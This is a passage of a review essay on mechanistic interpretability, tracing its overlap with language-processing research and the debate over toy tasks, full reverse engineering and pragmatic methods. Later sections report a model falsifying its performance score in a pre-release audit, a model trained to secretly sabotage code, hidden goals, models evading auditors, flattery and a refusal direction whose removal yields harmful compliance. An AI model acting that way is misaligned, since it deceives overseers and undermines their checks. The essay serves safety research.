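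Mechanistic researchers therefore rediscovered the problem, or at least renamed it. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic added an account in 2022 of when superposition works. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to store three features. It can give the features directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length 1, at angles of 120° to each other, and add them up:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃

A later layer can read feature i by computing max(0, dᵢ·h). The dot product of any two different directions is −½, which has these consequences:

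| Active features | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

If one feature is active, the interference with the others is negative and the max(0, …) removes it. If two are active, each reading is half of what it should be. A network can therefore use fewer neurons than features when the features rarely occur together. Disentanglement methods usually try to give each property its own dimension, which is impossible for three features in two neurons, so the superposition account differs from disentanglement.

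One reader defended the school, saying that different groups often work on the same idea under different names and that this can be useful. The reader also doubted that any older paper made the same points with similar experiments. Casper replied that he was concerned less with citations than with the confusion and repeated work he thought the new vocabulary had caused. The example above supports the reader on originality, but Casper has a good point about the vocabulary, since a student who searches for "polysemantic neurons" is unlikely to find the older methods for disentangling them.

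#### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, an idea language researchers had also used. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, to make each number easier to interpret. When mechanistic researchers published their own results in 2023, the language researcher Shauli Ravfogel objected that many of the claims in one post had already been published. He made an exception for the autoencoder, but suspected that many of the findings didn't require it.

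The mechanistic researchers applied the method to the hidden states of transformers, where the same word has different activations in different sentences, and by mid-2024 they were using it on models with billions of parameters. They were open about its origin, and Anthropic's main 2023 report has "dictionary learning", the established name for this family of methods, in its title. The charge of reinvention is weakest for this technique, although Ravfogel's complaint about the findings may still be right.

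#### Older and newer precedents

Barez and colleagues point to a precedent for the aim of reverse engineering networks. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. A finite-state automaton is a simple machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1. Extracting an automaton recovers an algorithm from the network, though these networks were far smaller than InceptionV1.

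Ideas also travelled from the forums to the universities. In 2020 an anonymous LessWrong author, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the table of weights that normally produces the final output:

z = W_out · h

The result shows which next word the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that researchers quickly adopted the method for many transformers. A language researcher who read only conference papers could have missed the method when it first appeared.

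### How good the evidence for a split is

Much of this history depends on Saphra and Wiegreffe, both members of the language community. They assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and contacts, so the two communities have separate social networks partly by definition. Their evidence of friction is a set of social media posts, mostly by language researchers. The posts show that some prominent people were annoyed, but not how often mechanistic papers failed to cite relevant work.

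Casper knew the mechanistic community from the inside, so his account is useful but not neutral. To show how narrow the community's interests were, he used a survey he had co-written, in which only one of 21 subsections was about circuits and only four relied largely on work from the safety community. Those numbers depend on how he and his co-authors divided up the subject. He also used the word "reinvented" too loosely. For example, he applied it to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, when his argument was that mechanistic researchers had overlooked a relevant field. A reader reasonably called this far too strong.

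Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the same clash and conclude that it led to a productive dialogue, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for their account of it. They also say that both communities had AI safety as their goal. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't support this, since they describe concern about catastrophic risk as typical of the mechanistic side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's own evidence is a search of publication databases. In Web of Science, "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024. They warn that such searches miss forum posts and papers that don't use the term, so the figures are a poor measure of the school's real size.

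A better test would be to count how many mechanistic papers from 2021 to 2023 cited the closest earlier work from language research. None of these authors did that.

#### Citations and a survey

The largest data set addresses a different question, how much interpretability research has influenced language processing in general. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a network of 185,384 papers, starting with everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023 and adding the papers that these cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

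The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, although this was also true of other tracks.

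In the survey, 133 people considered interpretability research important and only nine said it didn't affect their own work. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability themselves rated its effect on progress lower than others did. The citations also support a modest view of its influence, since 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

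These results make it harder to excuse the gaps in citation. The older literature was growing quickly and was well known in its own field, so a newcomer who looked at the main language conferences would have found it. The results don't show whether newcomers looked. Mosbach and colleagues left out BlackboxNLP, the general machine learning conferences, the forums and Anthropic's articles, where most mechanistic work appeared. A program predicted the track of most papers in the network, and in two checks it recognised interpretability papers correctly 78% and 88% of the time. The survey probably attracted people who already liked the subject, and 41% of respondents were PhD students.

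### Convergence, 2024–2026

BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had made little use of the specialised language venues. One obstacle was ACL's preprint policy, which ACL changed in 2024 and which had discouraged people who wanted to share results early.

The two groups also began to organise events together. The organisers of the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, in 2024, included Nanda as well as Mor Geva from language processing and Atticus Geiger, whose interchange interventions predate most patching by the mechanistic school. David Bau, a co-author of Network Dissection and the ROME paper, helped organise a New England workshop series that began the same year. Language researchers were by then reading Anthropic's articles. The influential works in Mosbach and colleagues' study include the 2021 article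 that popularised the term "residual stream" for the running total that each transformer layer reads from and adds to.

Ambition probably did as much as goodwill to bring the two communities together. When the computer scientist Sasha Rush asked people about to start a PhD what excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and student interest gave language researchers good reasons to adopt the label.

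Researchers then began to apply the word "mechanistic" to earlier work as well. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of mechanistic milestones includes the 2020 causal mediation study, which came from outside the school. Barez and colleagues go back further and count Hinton's 1986 work as part of the field's history. Some researchers now call the original goal of complete reverse engineering "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, because the plain term no longer implies that goal.

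Barez and colleagues' survey is a product of this convergence. Barez helped to organise the 2024 ICML workshop, and his 26 co-authors include Saphra, Geva and Yanai Elazar, who developed amnesic probing. They also include Sara Hooker, who co-wrote one of the early critiques of saliency maps, and Bengio, whose work on entanglement the mechanistic school had neglected, according to Casper. But neither Olah nor Nanda is a co-author, and only one author gives Anthropic as an affiliation. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers from the older tradition have accepted the name than that the school's founders now work closely with them.

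## The dispute over toy tasks, full understanding and usefulness

Researchers from the two communities share workshops and often use the same name for their work, but they still disagree about what interpretability should achieve. In 2023, Casper argued that the mechanistic school mostly explained things that didn't need a neural network. By the end of 2025, the school had split over the goal of complete reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's team had given it up, while a researcher at OpenAI was defending it.

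### Casper's four criticisms

Casper thought that at least one of four criticisms applied to each paper in a particular set, which included *Zoom In*, the induction heads report, the name-completion circuit and Nanda's study of modular addition.

Casper began with cherry-picking. A network has thousands of neurons and millions of weights, so a researcher who looks for long enough will find a few that seem to form a neat mechanism. Casper also cited a 2020 result by Ramanujan and colleagues, who took a large image classifier with random weights and, without training any of them, deleted connections until the remainder classified photographs well. A search for a part of a network that performs a task can therefore succeed even when the whole network can't perform it.

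He objected to toy models and tasks because they make the hardest step easy. Someone who studies modular addition already knows several ways to do it and can check the network for those. But people use neural networks for tasks that nobody can write a program for, so the explanation of a dangerous failure will probably be one that nobody has guessed.

This leads to poor scaling, because human experts came up with the explanations by hand. Casper thought that automating this step was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. A reader thought that bar was too high, and suggested that human labour only has to grow much more slowly than the networks. If it grew with the logarithm of a network's size, for example, making the network 1,000 times larger would add the same amount of work whatever its original size.

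Casper's last criticism was that the school had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He argued that people shouldn't favor a method for being difficult or interesting when a simple one does the same thing better. Olah and colleagues, for instance, had generated images to show what a neuron responds to, then used ordinary photographs to confirm their interpretation. Casper asked why they didn't just use the photographs. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two images would activate a unit more. People were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs that activated the unit strongly, and 82% after seeing generated images. A reader replied that generated images can reveal which aspect of a photograph matters. Casper accepted this, but still wanted tests on tasks.

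He wrote that the explanations in the studies of curve detectors and modular addition left little room for plausible doubt, and he wanted exploratory work to continue as a smaller share of the total.

### What small models can show

One defence of small models is that they can reveal principles that also hold in large ones. Anthropic's researchers worked out how induction heads operate in tiny transformers before they looked for them in larger models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery with leading to better state-space models, a family of language models that largely replace attention with a running summary of the text. This is a practical benefit, but it came from designing new networks rather than finding faults in existing ones.

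Casper had also set two challenges to test whether mechanistic methods worked on networks that the people using the methods had not chosen. He trained two small networks on labelling rules he had made up, and asked people to recover each rule and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months, with some reservations about the second.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule used the total difference in pixel values between an image x and a secret reference image r:

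d = Σ |xᵢ − rᵢ|

The label was 1 if d was small or large, and 0 if it was in between. The network had learned detectors for images that resembled the reference and "anti-detectors" for images very unlike it, and it answered 1 if either kind was active. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the solvers' account, supports this explanation with interventions and causal scrubbing. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. However, he had published the reference image as a hint, and another person used it to find the rule without mechanistic analysis.

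The second network, a one-layer transformer, labelled pairs of whole numbers. The rule for the correct labels combined several awkward conditions, such as whether x² was less than 200√y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network chose its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could, because the network had not learned it. It labelled most points correctly by interpolating from nearby examples.

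Casper accepted the solution and concluded, pessimistically, that if networks usually interpolate, researchers who look for a neat program inside them will usually be disappointed. One small network is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since his other challenge network had learned something easy to describe. The result does show that a good account of a mechanism may contain no program that would make sense to a programmer. Casper called both challenges "completely toy", so they are much stronger evidence against the charge of cherry-picking than against the charge of triviality.

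### Studies of production models

Anthropic has since applied mechanistic methods to models it sells. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a short prompt took a person hours to analyse.

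Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that needs much less labour. It starts from the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. The problem with that shortcut is that a network can represent the same information differently in different layers. The new method, the Jacobian lens, estimates a correction. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, researchers compute for each layer ℓ

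J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. J therefore estimates how a small change in the middle layer usually affects what the model will produce, now or later. To read an activation h, researchers compute

scores = softmax(W_out · norm(Jh))

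where norm rescales the numbers as the model itself does before its output step. The highest-scoring words are the ones that h generally makes the model more likely to say. Setting J to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

The researchers tested these readings with interventions:

- For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the readings but not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.
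- The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This suggests that all four answers depended on one shared representation.
- With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name the language as French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The third test refines the claim by showing that the model represents the language in at least two ways, and that the lens captures only the one the model uses to answer questions. When the researchers removed the lens's most active patterns throughout a text, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before.

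Anthropic has also used the lens to look for misconduct. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a file to falsify its performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it wrote the numbers. An auditor could have caught this by reading the model's actions. The lens was more clearly useful on a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, because the readings included "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where the model's output looked unremarkable.

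The complaint about toy models is therefore out of date, at least for Anthropic's work, but the complaint about toy tasks still partly holds. Counting a spider's legs doesn't require a frontier model, and the researchers could check that answer because they already knew the intermediate step. The audit examples are closer to real problems, but they are individual cases, so cherry-picking remains a concern. Reading the lens takes little labour, but its patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the basic method only finds concepts that correspond to a single token. To meet Casper's demand for usefulness, auditors with the lens would have to catch more faults than auditors who spent the same time on prompts and transcripts.

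### Different jobs for interpretability

Part of the dispute comes from using the word "interpretability" for several goals. Zachary Lipton made this point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), before the mechanistic school existed. He found that people wanted interpretability to provide trust, evidence about causes in the world, confidence that a model would work in new settings, useful information for human decision-makers, and fair decisions. A method can serve one of these goals and fail another. He also distinguished transparency, which lets people understand how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations such as saliency maps.

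In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make important decisions with models that are understandable from the start, instead of adding explanations to black-box models. She reasoned that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because then it would be an equivalent model and could replace the original. If a simple explanation agrees with a complicated model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected can't know whether their case is in that 10%.

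Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can take more than 100 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Florida, this set of rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
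- has more than three prior offences.

Anyone can see that these rules use age and sex, and can argue about whether they should. This is a strong case for using such rules when the data are records with a few meaningful entries. The case is much weaker for language, where nobody has written a short set of rules that can compete with a large model. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem because they need a good list of concepts. Google DeepMind sees no sign that inherently interpretable designs will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

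### The case against analysing the parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that reverse engineering is the wrong way to study any complex system. Meteorologists predict the weather using quantities such as pressure, which describe many molecules together, rather than by following each molecule. Interpretability researchers, they say, should likewise study patterns across many neurons.

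Hendrycks and Hiscott's most distinctive argument is about compression. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If a paragraph captured everything important, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked as well. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to omit the unusual cases in which AI systems are most likely to be dangerous.

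This is a good argument against a short and complete explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a long explanation that people search by computer, or a short one that covers a single behaviour. The argument also applies to its proponents' own alternative, representation engineering, which finds directions for concepts such as honesty and changes activations along them. A direction for honesty leaves out nearly everything about a model, including how it behaves in most unusual cases.

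Hendrycks and Hiscott also list techniques that raised hopes and then disappointed. Several, including saliency maps, are not mechanistic in the school's own sense, and the randomisation test they cite against saliency maps discredited only some kinds. Their best example is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

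Potts replies to this kind of pessimism that biologists haven't given up on studying living things, and that neural networks should be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can copy a network, rerun it and change any number in it. But building a system doesn't guarantee that a readable account of it exists, as Casper's second challenge showed on a small scale.

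### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team reached a less sweeping conclusion in December 2025. It argued that an additional researcher would do more good by working on a problem that matters for safety and measuring progress with a task, but it didn't call reverse engineering useless or ask everyone to stop doing it.

The team starts from a goal it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. The goal concerns future models, which nobody can experiment on yet, so the team chooses a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing one behaviour that depends on recognising a test. It then tries the simplest methods that might work, including prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probes and steering, and develops new methods only if these fail.

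The team still makes room for curiosity, but it tries to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is getting anywhere. It then looks for a prediction that would show the insight is real and that doesn't rely on interpretability's own vocabulary. For example, showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature with a suitable label is active.

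A proxy task can mislead researchers too. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching sentences such as "I should lie now", but miss any model that deceives people without writing such sentences. Google DeepMind therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

The team gives several reasons for abandoning complete reverse engineering:

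- Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and bigger ones keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones missed.
- Backup components make the results of interventions hard to read.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use tools over many turns. An explanation of a single prediction covers very little of that.

These views are based on a picture of networks as having a readable structure that drives the main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. The team thinks the field's successes have come from the readable structure, and is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained.

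### Gao's defence of full understanding

Days later, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can stop the program, inspect everything, and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it is simply cooperative.

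He also argues that engineers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future systems. A steering vector that works on today's model for unknown reasons might fail on the next one without warning.

Gao also rejects the idea that progress in ambitious research can't be measured. To test an explanation of a feature, for example, researchers can use it to predict the feature's activations, replace the real activations with the predictions and measure how much worse the network performs. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Techniques therefore have plenty of room for measurable improvement, but they are still far from the goal.

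His main evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. OpenAI's researchers explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a stricter test, in which they replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages over the whole range of training text, rather than over the task alone.

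The comparison is less impressive than it looks from the numbers because, as Gao acknowledges, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the GPT-2 study explained a model that already existed. Training models this way brings part of the mechanistic school closer to Rudin's position that people should build models they can understand. The training method can't scale to the largest models, but Gao hopes that a fully understood small model would teach researchers how to understand the next one up.

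A reader questioned whether anyone could achieve full understanding. Suppose it means being able to answer any question about a model, given enough time. To be certain of an answer, a person has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would change it, which requires knowing the whole network. If good but uncertain arguments are enough, the reader couldn't see how the ambitious programme differed from the pragmatic one. I think the most defensible version of Gao's position is about direction.

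 His tests reward an explanation for covering more of a network, even if no explanation ever covers all of it.

### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

In 2026, a critic of the pragmatic programme objected that it judges work both by how well it explains a model and by how much it improves a result, and that the second standard tends to replace the first. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than prompting, but under this programme it has to beat prompting on the same task. Projects then survive if they improve a task result, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critic's example was natural language autoencoders, whose developers acknowledge that the autoencoders' sentences can describe things the activations don't contain. Such a tool could do well on a monitoring task and still describe the model inaccurately.

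Google DeepMind has a partial answer, because a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, its researchers had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did. Prompting might have produced the same compliance with less effort, but it wouldn't have tested the claim.

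The worry that strict limits stop good projects is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pragmatic programme's leading example, began when researchers wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team replies that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so other researchers need stricter limits. That may be right, but a handful of successful projects can't show how many good ideas a two-week limit would have stopped.

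### What evidence would move each side

Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the claim. To show that a model recognises a test, an auditor has to find one representation and demonstrate its effect. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder, because the auditor needs some reason to believe that the unexplained part contains nothing important. The 2025 auditing game tested only the easier kind of claim, since its model did have a hidden goal. A harder version would mix such models with harmless ones and include some that researchers had trained to evade the auditors' tools. Gao's case would be weaker if auditors with partial tools could reliably tell the harmless models from the others, but if they kept approving models with hidden goals, that would be a serious problem for the pragmatic programme.

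Researchers could also test whether task scores reflect understanding by ranking several methods on one task and checking whether the ranking holds on a different task and on the next generation of models. The results so far are discouraging, since the rank of linear probes in AxBench depended on whether the task was detection or steering. A better test would be whether people who did well on a task with a given method can also predict the model's behavior in situations the task didn't cover. If they can't, a high score justifies using the method but not believing its explanation.

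The disagreement about time is the hardest to settle by experiment. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of human-level AI arriving in two to five. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's change of mind as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". These can have the same expected value, since a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit of 10 both come to 5. The choice therefore depends on the actual probabilities and benefits, and on how many people are already pursuing each option.

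One supporter of Gao's programme thought people should judge it by what it could achieve in ten years with extensive help from AI systems. Such progress would be more credible if researchers built a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 (OpenAI's 2018 language model), which is the milestone Gao proposes, or if AI systems could do reliable interpretability research themselves. If neither happens while models keep getting more capable, the case for simpler methods gets stronger.

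Potts conceded in August 2025 that he could not point to a safety success from interpretability. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from circuit analysis. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, soon after Potts's concession, may be such a success, although the cause of the extra misbehaviour remains uncertain. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to stop working as the stakes rise.
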